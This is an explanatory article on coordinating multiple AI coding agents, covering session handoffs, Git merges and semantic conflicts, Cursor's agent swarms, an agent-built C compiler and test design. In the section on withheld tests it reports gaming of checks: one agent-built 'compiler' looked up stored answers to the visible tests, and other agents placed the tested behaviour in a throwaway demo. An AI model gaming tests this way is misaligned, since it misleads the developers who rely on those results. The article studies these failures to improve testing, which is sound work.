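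The agents exchanged plenty of information but often used it badly. In 37.2% of the runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, agents answered before they heard from enough of the others. In 28.6%, they received all the data but calculated the wrong answer. Shared files did not solve the problem, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse with them (31.5%) than with messages sent to everyone (40.4%). Putting one agent in charge did not always help either, because on the hardest problems that agent had too much to process. The agents were solving puzzles rather than building software, but a main agent that collects reports from many sub-agents faces a similar job.

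### How the remedies compare

Keeping the whole conversation avoids losing information to a summary. In Min and Chen's AppWorld experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1% of tasks with the full history and 76.8% with ordinary summaries. This works only while the history fits in the context window, and a longer window doesn't help a sub-agent that never receives the conversation.

The harness can instead save every message and let the agent search the record, as *You don't need long context* proposes. This keeps facts that a summary would drop, although *Slipstream* (2026) warns that searches can go wrong when the stored fragments are noisy or similar to one another. The agent also won't search unless it realises that something is missing. In *AutoCompact* (2026), the agent chooses when to summarise, ideally after finishing a stage of the work, and the original task always stays in its context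 unchanged.

Carlini's compiler agents used progress files, which record what exists and what remains for a new session to do. The closest evidence for their value is the gain of 16 to 22 percentage points in LoLBench, but the information there was accurate by design. A progress file that an agent writes at the end of a session can contain the same guesses as a summary.

A decision record briefly notes a decision, the reason for it and the alternatives that failed. It is the only one of these remedies designed to preserve reasons and rejected approaches, but the evidence for it is indirect. CAM's repairs show that clearer documents can fix a failed program, and developers in Perry and Stieg's survey ranked having clear documentation or an expert to consult second among ways to prevent faults. None of these experiments compares agents with and without decision records.

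The case for executable checks is the strongest, because the next agent can run them without relying on anyone's account of the code. SWE-Maintain's gap almost disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests. But Pan and colleagues did not test whether agents that can run those tests would keep the code working. Many projects would also need new tests first. For 108 of the 300 tasks, the researchers had to write their own because the developers had changed no tests or had written tests that could not detect the change.

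An incomplete change can also pass its tests. In the parse_crontab project, the developers had adapted a whole module to Python 3, while an agent adapted only the lines that its task exercised. The agent's version passed the tests for that task and the next. Code later added to the module relied on the developers' wider change, and eight of ten tests then failed.

This evidence suggests prioritising executable checks in a handoff, then the original request and a list of relevant files. The evidence for decision records is weaker, but they take so little effort that they are still worth adding. A searchable log can serve as a fallback.

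### A handoff checklist

No experiment has tried all of these steps together, but each addresses a loss described above.

1. Run all the earlier tests before changing anything, and save the results. Repair or report any failure before building on the code. If the tests do not cover behaviour that the new task relies on, write some that do.

2. Pass on the user's original request word for word, together with any later corrections. A summary can accompany the request but should not replace it.

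3. Give a source for every fact in the notes, such as a file, a test result or a message from the user. Label everything else as a guess. "Checkout expects dollars (not checked)" gives the next agent a reason to open the checkout module.

4. Record each important decision with its reason, and each rejected approach with the result that ruled it out. For the shop, a sentence about expired discounts could save the next session from repeating the experiment.

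5. List the known defects and add a failing test for each where possible. The next agent can overlook a line in a note more easily than a failed test.

6. List the files and functions that the next task probably affects, including code in other modules that calls them. The next agent should treat the list as a starting point and search for more.

7. Turn structural rules into automatic checks. A build script can reject any module other than the price module that reads the price table.

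8. Compare notes from different agents with one another before using them. One agent should do this, with a list of the reports it needs, and should not start until it has them all.

9. Save the full log where the next agent can search it, and put its location in the notes.

10. At the end of the session, add tests for the new behaviour and run the whole set again.

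## Merging the parts

Agents that work one after another inherit finished code, but when agents work in parallel, each changes its own copy, and a tool, a model or a person then has to combine the copies.

### How a three-way merge works

Git usually combines two copies with a three-way merge. It compares each copy, block by block, with the merge base, which is the most recent version the two copies have in common. The base shows whether one agent added a line or the other deleted it. If only one agent changed a block, Git takes that agent's version. If both made the same change, Git keeps it. If they made different changes, Git reports a conflict for someone else to resolve.

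Suppose the shop's price module returns prices in cents, and a function called `charge` takes an amount in cents, rounds it and bills the customer's card. Agent A changes the price module to return dollars and adapts the checkout, the only code that calls the module. At the same time, agent B adds $3.00 gift wrapping in a new file.

| Line | Merge base | Agent A | Agent B | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
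| `prices.py`, line 1 | `def get_price(item):` | Unchanged | Unchanged | Base line |
| `prices.py`, line 2 | `return cents[item]` | `return cents[item] / 100` | Unchanged | A's line |
| `checkout.py`, line 1 | `charge(get_price(item))` | `charge(get_price(item) * 100)` | Unchanged | A's line |
| `gift.py`, line 1 | No such file | No such file | `charge(get_price(item) + 300)` | B's line |

No row contains two different changes, so Git reports no conflict. In B's own copy, a wrapped mug costs 1999 + 300 = 2299 cents, or $22.99. In the merged version, the sum is 19.99 + 300 = 319.99, which `charge` rounds to 320 cents, so the customer pays $3.20. An unwrapped mug still costs $19.99. Git compares text and does not check which functions a file calls, so the link between `gift.py` and `prices.py` does not affect the merge.

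Git would also merge the files cleanly if agent A had renamed the function to `price_in_dollars`. But then `gift.py` would call a function that no longer exists. A compiler would reject the program, but Python would not raise an error until a customer chose gift wrapping.

### Four kinds of conflict

In *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts*, Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2011) distinguish textual, build and test conflicts. They replayed 1,694 merges from the histories of three human-written projects (Git, the Perl 5 language and the storage system Voldemort), then built each result and ran its tests. The last row of the table below covers semantic conflicts that no test catches.

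| Kind of conflict | What happens | What reports it | Share of merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | Both sides change the same lines in different ways | The version-control tool | 16% |
| Build | The edits merge cleanly, but the program does not build | The compiler or build script | 1% |
| Test | The program builds but fails a test | The test suite | 6% |
| Uncaught semantic | The program passes its tests but behaves wrongly | Nothing | Unknown, within the remaining 76% |

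Git reported only 266 of the 399 conflicts the researchers detected. About 9% of the merges it accepted as clean produced a program that did not build or failed its tests. Conflict rates varied widely between projects. In Perl 5, 28% of merges led to test conflicts and 8% to textual ones, while in Git's own history the figures were 4% and 17%.

In one merge in the Voldemort project, Git combined two branches that differed by more than 63,000 lines without reporting a conflict. The merged code contained an invalid settings file and failed a test that neither branch had failed.

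A semantic conflict arises when two edits are correct separately but cause unintended behaviour together. Tools cannot determine what developers intended, so according to *RefFilter* (2025), researchers look for "interference" instead. Two edits interfere if the merged program loses behaviour that one of them introduced, or behaviour of the base version that neither was meant to change. The wrapped mug is an example of interference, and it becomes a test conflict only if a test covers buying one.

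### How often agents' edits conflict

Most counts of merge conflicts in agents' work cover only textual conflicts, because researchers can find these by replaying a merge without building the program. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) replayed 107,026 agent-written pull requests against the shared code and found textual conflicts in 27.7%. Their sample excludes merged pull requests, so the rate does not apply to agents' work in general. The rate rose with the size of the change, from about 10% for pull requests that changed around two lines to nearly 30% for those that changed around 25, and levelled off at about a third.

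Two open pull requests can also conflict with each other. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Of these, 79% were open at the same time as another in the same repository. They merged 716 such pairs and found textual conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same product, such as two from Codex, and 41.7% of pairs from different products.

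The same team later withdrew the suggestion that mixing products makes conflicts more likely. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026), they compared 60 repositories that had both kinds of pair and found conflict rates of 28% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

Assigning agents different files does not rule out textual conflicts either. In 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the two pull requests had edited no file in common. They probably conflicted because their branches started from different versions of the shared code. The newer branch also contains changes other people made in the meantime, which can clash with the older branch's edits. Subramanian and colleagues managed to move the edits of 48 of these pairs to a common starting point, and all 48 then merged cleanly.

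There is much less evidence on semantic conflicts. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example that could occur in the shop. Agent A makes `get_price` keep recent prices in memory, and makes the existing update function clear the in-memory copy of any price it changes. Agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. The edits merge cleanly, but after a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, `get_price` can still return 100.

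To measure such failures, the researchers ran the same tests on each edit alone and on the merged code. Let F_A and F_B be the sets of tests that fail with edit A alone and with edit B alone, and let F_M be the set that fails after the merge. The measure is |F_M \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|, the number of tests that fail after the merge but pass with each edit alone.

They first applied this to 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a framework for building websites, and had agents redo both changes in each pair. One of 834 runs showed a failure of this kind. They then built tasks in which a script changed a Django function while an agent, working from the old version, wrote code that called it. In these tasks, 97% of 108 runs failed after merging. When the agent received a short, accurate message about the change, 82% of runs succeeded.

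Neither failure rate measures how often ordinary parallel work fails. The real changes had already been reviewed, which may have removed such conflicts, and the constructed tasks were designed to contain a breaking change.

Xia and colleagues also found that these failures are easy to overcount. At first, they tested each edit only on its own task's tests. Some edits broke the other task's tests even without the merge, but this showed up only in the merged code, so it looked like a conflict. The 6% that Brun and colleagues report for test conflicts may include similar cases, because they assumed that each developer's version had passed its tests before the merge.

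### What separate copies prevent and what they postpone

A common precaution is to give each agent its own Git worktree, a separate working folder linked to the same history. While the agents work, this prevents lost updates, in which one agent saves its version of a file over another's changes. Conflicting writes were the most common type of failure in Li and colleagues' runs.

Updates can still disappear later. An agent resolving a merge conflict may keep only its own version. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes another case, in which the harness gives a task to a second agent while the first is still running. The first has no information about the reassignment and may write its result over newer work. To prevent this, the harness can number each assignment and reject writes with an old number.

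Working in separate copies delays the problems caused by decisions based on stale state, but doesn't prevent them. Agent B's gift-wrapping code was correct for the version B had read, and B could not see that A had since changed the unit. The longer B works without fetching A's changes, the more of them it can miss. Among the human developers that Brun and colleagues studied, textual conflicts lasted 9.8 days on average, with a median of 1.6 days. In 93% of all conflicts, the two copies could have merged safely earlier.

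Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, points out that agents in separate folders may still use the same test database or cloud account. They may also generate the same code library from different versions of a database layout. Each agent's tests can pass before the two versions of the library are merged.

Merging can also make earlier test results out of date. If agent A tests the base with its own edit and agent B tests the base with B's, neither has tested the version with both edits, which is the one customers will use. A quick check after merging may not be enough. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* tracked what happened after main agents edited code that several features relied on. Between two saved snapshots, programs lost passing tests in 4% of cases when the agent then checked broadly, 11% when it checked only selected behaviour and 20% when it did not check. But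 most of this difference came from one project, and when the researchers counted the loss of even a single test, the rates were 36%, 40% and 42%. Of the 197 tests lost after such edits, 108 never passed again.

### Testing each change in a merge queue

A merge queue makes sure the version a team tests is the version it merges. Finished pull requests wait in line, and for each one the queue builds a temporary version from the current shared code, the changes ahead of it and the new change. It runs the tests on this version and merges the change only if they pass.

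Suppose A's and B's pull requests are waiting in the queue, followed by an unrelated one, C. The queue tests the shared code with A, then with A and B, then with all three. It can run these tests at the same time by assuming that the earlier changes will pass. If the version with A and B fails, the queue sends B's change back and tests C again on top of A alone.

The queue catches the mug's incorrect $3.20 total if B has written a test that calls the real `get_price` and expects $22.99. If B's test uses a stand-in that returns 1999, the test passes in the queue as well, and the fault reaches the shared code.

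A team can look for conflicts before the work reaches the queue. Brun and colleagues built a tool called Crystal that merges developers' saved work in the background, builds it and runs the tests, then warns them of any conflict. Checking for textual conflicts is fast. Subramanian and colleagues found that replaying a merge took a median of 0.02 seconds in their logs, and they advise checking every pair instead of predicting which will conflict. Builds and tests take much longer. If each test run takes ten minutes and the queue handles one change at a time, it can merge at most 144 changes a day.

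### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, has run projects that produce changes much faster than that. In early 2026, it had a "swarm" of agents build a web browser over a week. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports a peak of about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour.

Several earlier designs had failed. In one, agents of equal rank coordinated through a shared file that each had to lock before editing. Some did not release the lock, and 20 agents got no more done than one to three would have. Another design had an integrator that controlled quality and merging, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed it. In the final design, planner agents divided the work and workers carried it out in separate copies of the repository. Each worker sent its planner a report of its work, findings and concerns.

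Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be correct. With that requirement, one small mistake could halt the whole project while many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. Lin says the swarm kept a small, steady number of errors after the change, and suggests having an agent regularly repair a snapshot of the code before release. This may work for errors that break the build, because other agents run into them. The $3.20 mug would not stop any agent's work, so no agent would have a reason to fix it.

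The browser was a proof of concept. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

### Cursor's rebuild of SQLite

In July 2026, Cursor compared an improved swarm with the old one. Each had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in Rust. The swarms had SQLite's 835-page manual but no access to its original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor graded the results with sqllogictest, a set of millions of database queries with known answers, and did not tell the swarms about this test set.

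In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports results for four combinations of models. After four hours, the new swarm answered 73% to 85% of the queries correctly, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. All four versions of the new swarm later reached 100%.

Cursor replaced Git with its own version-control system, which it says can handle peaks of about 1,000 commits per second. Every change passes through this system, so Cursor built some of its remedies for coordination failures there.

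| Failure | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Split-brain design | Two planners unknowingly built the same thing in different ways | Planners make the design decisions and give each question to only one branch of the work |
| Contention | Planners repeatedly reversed each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and the compiler checks the code's references to them |
| Merge conflicts | Workers overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own | A neutral agent resolves the conflict |
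| Megafiles | Many agents added to the same file until it was huge | The system blocks new commits to the file while another agent splits it |
| Ossification | Agents avoided changing core code even when it needed changing | An agent may break the core on purpose and leave a comment, which others find when their code fails to build |

The last remedy makes a possible hidden failure visible only if the change breaks the build. Renaming `get_price` would alert agent B, but making it return dollars would not.

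The old and new swarms differed most in the runs with the model Grok 4.5. The old swarm made 68,000 commits in about two hours and had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, 7,771 of them in a single file. The new one had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Much of this drop came from the new swarm committing at about one seventieth of the old one's pace. If that pace held, conflicts still fell from about one per commit to at most one for every two commits. The new swarm also avoided some duplicated work, keeping to nine Rust packages while the old one had spread to 54, including three separate ones for SQL, the database's query language.

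Cursor used several kinds of reviewers to find mistakes before other agents built on them. Some saw everything a worker had done, some saw only its output, and others saw only the codebase. Cursor also tried reviewers that used different models. Lin reports that no kind caught everything, but reviewers with different blind spots worked well together. Lin suspects these reviews contributed a good deal to the quality of the runs, but gives no figures for what each kind caught.

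The new swarm introduced all these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much any one of them helped. Lin also reports no comparison with a single agent. The test suite is also limited, since correct answers to queries don't show, for example, that the database would keep its data after a power cut.

There is little outside evidence on the code. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* repeats Cursor's figures and adds no tests. It also describes agent fleets as Cursor's core product, so the company has a commercial interest in the results. Cursor has published the code from one run, which used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout, but it graded that run only informally, and Lin says the company has given the code no more than an "initial glance".

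### Merging by tool, by model or by an owner

A merge tool is fast and consistent, but Git can combine edits automatically only when they do not overlap. Some newer tools avoid textual conflicts altogether by using CRDTs, data structures that let each copy accept edits independently and still end up with the same text as the others. *Building fine-grained version control for agents with Rust and Durable Objects* (Scandurra, 2026) describes one such system, DeltaDB.

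*CodeCRDT* (2025) used the same approach and had no textual conflicts, but in a preliminary check of 60 runs, an estimated 5 to 10% had semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations or mismatched types. Avoiding textual conflicts may even remove a useful warning, because Git reports a conflict when two agents make different edits to the same lines.

Line-by-line merging suits code better than the notes that agents write for one another. Chroma's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* reports that using Git to resolve conflicts in an early version of its shared memory for agents lost more finished work than any other method the company tried.

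Simple rules can settle many of the conflicts Git reports. Subramanian and colleagues compared 1,469 conflicting blocks with the code the projects eventually kept. Taking the later pull request's version matched that code in 50% of cases, taking the earlier one's in 28%, and keeping both in 13%. No rule matched in the 24% of cases where the project had written something else.

A model can write new code for such cases, but it needs to be told what both edits were for. Chacón Sartori's merging agent did well only with the full description, and most of the contradictory pairs in ParallACT still failed when a small model resolved conflicts. Cursor's neutral agent has no edit of its own to favour, though Lin does not say how often it gets a merge wrong. Hall warns that agents told to reconcile each other's edits often produce a third version that nobody intended. It is safer to record each agent's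 goal, then choose the behaviour that the product needs.

An owner can make that choice. For the shop, the owner would decide whether prices are in cents or dollars and then have one agent change its code. This slows the work, as Cursor found with its integrator, but four agents are much less likely than hundreds to overwhelm one owner. Hall also suggests letting several agents investigate while only one writes, which leaves nothing to merge.

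None of these studies compares the three methods on the same conflicts. A sensible arrangement is to let the tool combine edits that don't overlap, have a model propose solutions for the rest, and test every result in a merge queue. The owner should decide whenever two edits rest on different assumptions. But the owner gets no warning when edits merge cleanly, so the repository should require the owner's approval for any change to a shared function such as `get_price`. The owner could then tell agent B about the change to dollars before the gift-wrapping code is merged.

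## Testing the assembled program

The code that prices the mug at $1,999.00 will pass a merge queue if every test in the queue uses stand-ins for other modules. Some test has to run the real modules together, or at least check both against the same examples.

### Why tests of separate parts miss interface faults

When a test replaces part of a program with a stand-in, or mock, it can pass even if its author's assumption about that part is wrong. Agents may write such tests more often than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories and found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests. It did not examine whether those mocks hid any faults.

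Removing the stand-in does not help if one agent misreads the requirements and then writes both the code and its test. Suppose the price agent overlooks the words "before tax" in the contract and adds 8% to every price. Its module returns 2159 for the mug, its test expects 2159, and the test passes. If a second agent wrote the test from the contract without seeing the code, the test would expect 1999 and fail, exposing the mistake, unless that agent overlooked the same words.

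### A contract test and an end-to-end test for the mug

A contract test checks one module against examples from the interface contract. An end-to-end test runs the whole program the way a customer would use it. The table shows what happens if the contract specifies cents but the checkout agent still assumes dollars.

| Test | What runs | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price agent's own test | Real price module, stand-in checkout that takes cents | $19.99 | Passes |
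| Checkout agent's own test | Real checkout, stand-in price of 19.99 | $19.99 | Passes |
| Contract test of the price module | Real price module | 1999 | Passes |
| Contract test of checkout | Real checkout, stand-in price of 1999 from the contract | $19.99 | Fails: charges $1,999.00 |
| End-to-end test | Both real modules and the payment company's test server | $19.99 | Fails: charges $1,999.00 |

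The contract test shows that checkout is at fault, and the checkout agent can run it before the price module exists. The end-to-end test can't run until both modules exist, and it doesn't show which one is wrong. But it can also catch mistakes in anything the contract leaves out, such as which module applies a voucher.

Both tests need an expected value that comes from outside the program. An agent adding tests to a finished checkout might run it, see $1,999.00 and record that as the correct answer. The expected value, $19.99, should come from whoever set the price.

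### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

The sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents that wrote Carlini's compiler in early 2026 had no supervisor, so they used tests to decide what to do next. Most worked on whatever was failing, while a few had standing jobs such as merging duplicate code, improving speed or criticising the design. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build SQLite, Redis, the game Doom and a version of Linux that starts on three families of processor. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

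Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. A compiler's features share a lot of code, so a change made for one feature can alter the result for another. Carlini responded by adding an automatic test pipeline for new commits and stricter rules against breaking existing code.

Running every test took too long, so the harness had a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when its own edit had broken something. Samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the files. Despite these measures, when Carlini tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limits, new features and repairs frequently broke existing features.

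### Finding faults by mixing two compilers

When all sixteen agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini separated the bugs with the help of GCC, a mature compiler that served as a known-good reference, meaning a trusted program whose behaviour the new one should match. The method works as follows:

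1. The harness picks some of the kernel's files at random for the new compiler and compiles the rest, which is most of the kernel, with GCC.
2. It joins all the compiled files into one kernel and runs it.
3. If the kernel works, the new compiler has handled the selected files well enough. If the kernel breaks, the fault involves at least one of them.
4. After a failure, the harness recompiles some of the selected files with GCC and tries again. If the kernel now works, the fault involves a file that it has just switched. If the kernel still breaks, the files left with the new compiler are enough to cause the failure.
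5. The harness repeats this until few files are left, and an agent repairs the compiler.

When a single file causes the failure, halving the set of possible files with each build narrows 1,000 files to one in about ten builds. Different random selections of files also led agents to different bugs, so they could work in parallel again.

Halving can fail when two files work separately but break the kernel together, because the two may end up in different halves, which then both work. Carlini used delta debugging to find such pairs. This technique also tries removing smaller groups of files and keeps any removal after which the kernel still fails. In the example below, a kernel has eight files and breaks only when the new compiler compiles both file 3 and file 6.

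| Files given to the new compiler | Kernel | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Breaks | The fault is somewhere in these files |
| 1 to 4 | Works | These four are not enough to cause it |
| 5 to 8 | Works | It needs files from both halves |
| 3 to 8 | Breaks | Files 1 and 2 play no part |
| 3 to 6 | Breaks | Nor do files 7 and 8 |
| 4 to 6 | Works | File 3 is necessary |
| 3, 5 and 6 | Breaks | File 4 plays no part |
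| 3 and 6 | Breaks | Nor does file 5 |

Carlini does not say why the real pairs failed. Perhaps the new compiler's version of each file used somewhat more memory than GCC's, and only the two together exceeded a limit.

The same search would work for other programs divided among agents only if a trusted version of every part exists and fits the same interfaces. GCC met both conditions, but a new online shop, for example, would have no trusted checkout code to swap in.

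### What later tests of the compiler found

Carlini listed several limits from the start. The compiler could not produce code small enough for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, so it called GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into machine code and join the resulting files, were unfinished. It could not build every project, and its code ran more slowly than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimisation switched off.

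*CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent trial on a personal blog, found an interface fault. The new compiler processed all 2,844 C files in the trial's Linux build without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors when joining them. The blog traces these to malformed entries in tables that each compiled file passes to the linker. Carlini's demonstration had used GCC's assembler and linker, which may explain the different outcome. The trial also used the new compiler to build SQLite. That build gave correct answers, so tests that compare only answers would have missed its slowness, but it took over two hours on a benchmark that GCC's unoptimised build finished in 10 seconds.

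Silent errors were harder to find. Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools for testing compilers, used one called YARPGen, which writes random C programs and works out in advance what each should print. Whenever the new compiler got a program wrong, Regehr cut the program down to a few lines and had Codex repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, an overnight run of about 200,000 tests found no more silent errors. A second tool, Csmith, found none in a run of the same size.

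Two of the 11 bugs resemble the mispriced mug, judging by Codex's summaries. One part of the compiler needed the type that the C language assigns to a number, but another part gave it the type used to store the number. The two types can differ in size and in whether they allow negative numbers.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found a larger gap in *SpecBench* (2026) when they gave the compiler programs it should reject. The compiler passed 97.8% of 46 tests of single language features but only 83.3% of 299 broader tests. Almost all of the difference came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The agents had worked against a test suite that contains only valid programs, so they could pass it without writing checks that reject invalid ones.

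The compiler engineer Chris Lattner argued in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that several design choices were aimed at passing tests and that the compiler would not work well far beyond its test suite. These results show that he was right about invalid programs but too pessimistic about valid programs of the kind that Regehr's tools generate, since 11 small repairs were enough for those.

### What a reference settles and what it leaves open

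Tests take little effort to create when a reference program exists. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) had agents try many inputs on an existing program and used its behaviour as the expected result. A reference also makes it easy to check whether repairs have broken anything. In *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026), agents built another C compiler, and the researchers compared it with the established compiler Clang on 100 random programs. At first, 61 passed, six silently gave wrong results and 29 did not compile because of one kind of fault. Repairs fixed all six wrong results and 26 of the 29 compilation errors, and the original 61 still passed.

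But a trusted program can be wrong too. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reported finding more than 325 bugs with Csmith over three years. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code from valid input without a warning. Two correct compilers can also produce code that behaves differently, because C leaves the behaviour of some programs undefined. Codex once went badly wrong trying to "fix" how the compiler handled such a program, until Regehr noticed and discarded the work.

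Comparing the two programs also misses any fault they share. Shared faults are likely when both use the same library, as the next study shows.

### Ten Linux programs rebuilt from their manuals

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code with Opus 4.8 rebuild ten Linux utilities in C. The new versions ranged from about 400 to nearly 20,000 lines. The agents worked from the manuals and, where available, public tests, but could not read or run the originals. For each program, the agents wrote a checklist of features and a set of tests, then a design, then the code. Separate agents audited the result for missing features and security flaws. Within each stage, a main agent gave small tasks to new sub-agents.

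The researchers then fuzz-tested the programs, feeding them large amounts of random or mutated input and watching for crashes and hangs. They found 24 distinct failures, 19 in the human-written versions and five in the agents' versions. Three of those five came from existing libraries that the human-written versions also used. Both versions of `grep`, which searches text, hung on the same patterns because they relied on the same library, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault.

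This is good evidence that the agents' programs were robust, but this kind of fuzz testing does not check whether the output is correct. The agents' version of `tnftp`, a file-transfer program, avoided one crash because it silently discards accented letters and other characters outside the basic English set, which the original accepts. The agents' version therefore did better on the study's measure, even though it loses some of the user's input.

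The agents' tests made the software look more complete than it was. In `less`, which displays text files, 11 options did nothing, although 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option changed anything. According to the design, several options needed a particular way of scrolling, but no agent built it. As in the Lua interpreter, several features depended on the missing piece.

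The clearest case was `make`, which builds other programs from a list of instructions. It passed all the tests the agents had written and went through more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers tried it on the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL and FFmpeg. These builds exposed missing and half-finished features, which took about another week to complete. Building real software is an end-to-end test that needs no list of expected values, because the test is whether the build produces working software.

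### Choosing which combinations to test

Testers can't run every combination of inputs and settings, so they need to know how many factors must usually combine to trigger a fault. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, summarises six studies of software that included medical devices, a web browser and a NASA database. No failure needed more than four to six factors. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that about 40% of failures in a web server needed only a single value, such as an overlong file name. Another 30% needed two factors, and almost 90% needed three or fewer.

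Pairwise testing uses this pattern by covering every pair of values at least once. Suppose an order in the shop can have a half-price discount or none, gift wrapping ($3.00, never discounted) or none, and payment by card or voucher. That makes eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Discount | Gift wrapping | Payment | Expected total for a mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
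| 1 | None | No | Card | $19.99 |
| 2 | None | Yes | Voucher | $22.99 |
| 3 | Half price | No | Voucher | $10.00 |
| 4 | Half price | Yes | Card | $13.00 |

A tester can build the table by listing the four combinations of discount and wrapping, then choosing payments so that cards and vouchers each appear with every discount and every wrapping choice. There are 12 pairs of values and each test covers three, so four tests is the minimum. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten settings with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover every pair.

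These four tests would miss a fault that appears only when a customer uses a voucher for a wrapped, half-price mug. NIST therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors where strong assurance matters. It reports that in several studies, such tests found every fault that exhaustive testing did.

The evidence is limited because most of the studies examined failures that somebody had noticed and explained, which may leave out those that need a rare combination. The studies also counted input values and settings, not modules. Any purchase triggers the $1,999.00 mug error, but no table of combinations will expose it if the tests still use a stand-in for the price module.

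### Withholding some tests from the agents

An agent that can see a test can write code that satisfies that test and little else. Zhao and colleagues measured this on 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features but not tests that combined them. In a database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test could use all three in one query.

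Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the withheld ones varied widely. One database, written by a single agent, passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the withheld ones. It handled each feature in separate code, and because of an interface fault, the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had added.

The gap tended to grow with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. The researchers call the gap a measure of "reward hacking", but few of the failures they inspected were deliberate tricks. In the worst case, a program that was supposed to be a C compiler looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the withheld ones. The search procedure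 had earlier produced a real compiler, but discarded it because it passed only 53% of the visible tests.

When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features and let the agents see them, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task.

Hiding tests also has a drawback. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents that could see the tests from earlier tasks succeeded 4 to 5 percentage points more often. They could use the tests to notice when they had broken old behaviour and to learn names and conventions that later tasks relied on. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents asked for a software library built too little of it when they couldn't see the tests, but when they had the tests, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing.

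Developers can reasonably show agents the contract examples and the tests of finished features, while withholding end-to-end tests that combine features. A withheld test loses much of its value once an agent has seen the details of its failure, so a long project needs a supply of new tests. Random generators such as Csmith supply them for compilers, but for most programs somebody has to write them.

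### When there is no reference

New software usually has no older program to compare with, and agents are not yet good at writing complete tests from a description. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed descriptions of 165 command-line programs and asked for a full set of tests. It then ran those tests on versions of the programs with one planted fault each. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the faults, although programs it wrote from the same descriptions passed 91.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

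Most of the agents' tests were correct but covered too little. One description required a search command to accept several files, and the planted fault made the command ignore the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one file, so it missed the fault. Letting Sol run the original program raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so access to the original does not make up for poorly chosen inputs. The pooled tests of three models caught 59% of the faults, compared with 54% for Opus alone.

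Agents may catch a larger share of ordinary bugs, because these planted faults were unusually narrow. For 73% of them, only one of the benchmark's own tests caught the fault. But the descriptions were also unusually good, and Sol's score on 30 of the programs fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it had only the developers' documentation. Agents do better on small, precisely stated problems. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), an agent's tests for 41 programming-contest problems caught more wrong solutions than five other sets of tests did.

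Property-based tests don't need an expected answer for every input. The tester states a rule that should always hold, and a tool tries many random inputs to find one that breaks it. For the shop, one rule might be that adding gift wrapping never lowers the total. Testing that rule would expose the faulty merge that charged $3.20 for a wrapped mug and $19.99 for an unwrapped one, and nobody would have to work out the right price.

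How much a property-based test catches depends on the rule it checks. The rule "two mugs cost twice as much as one" would not catch a shop that mistakenly charges $1,999.00 for one mug and $3,998.00 for two. A better rule is that the customer pays the sum of the prices shown on the product pages, plus any wrapping, though this also misses the error if the pages and the checkout share it. Fuzz testing amounts to a property-based test with a very weak rule, that the program should neither crash nor hang.

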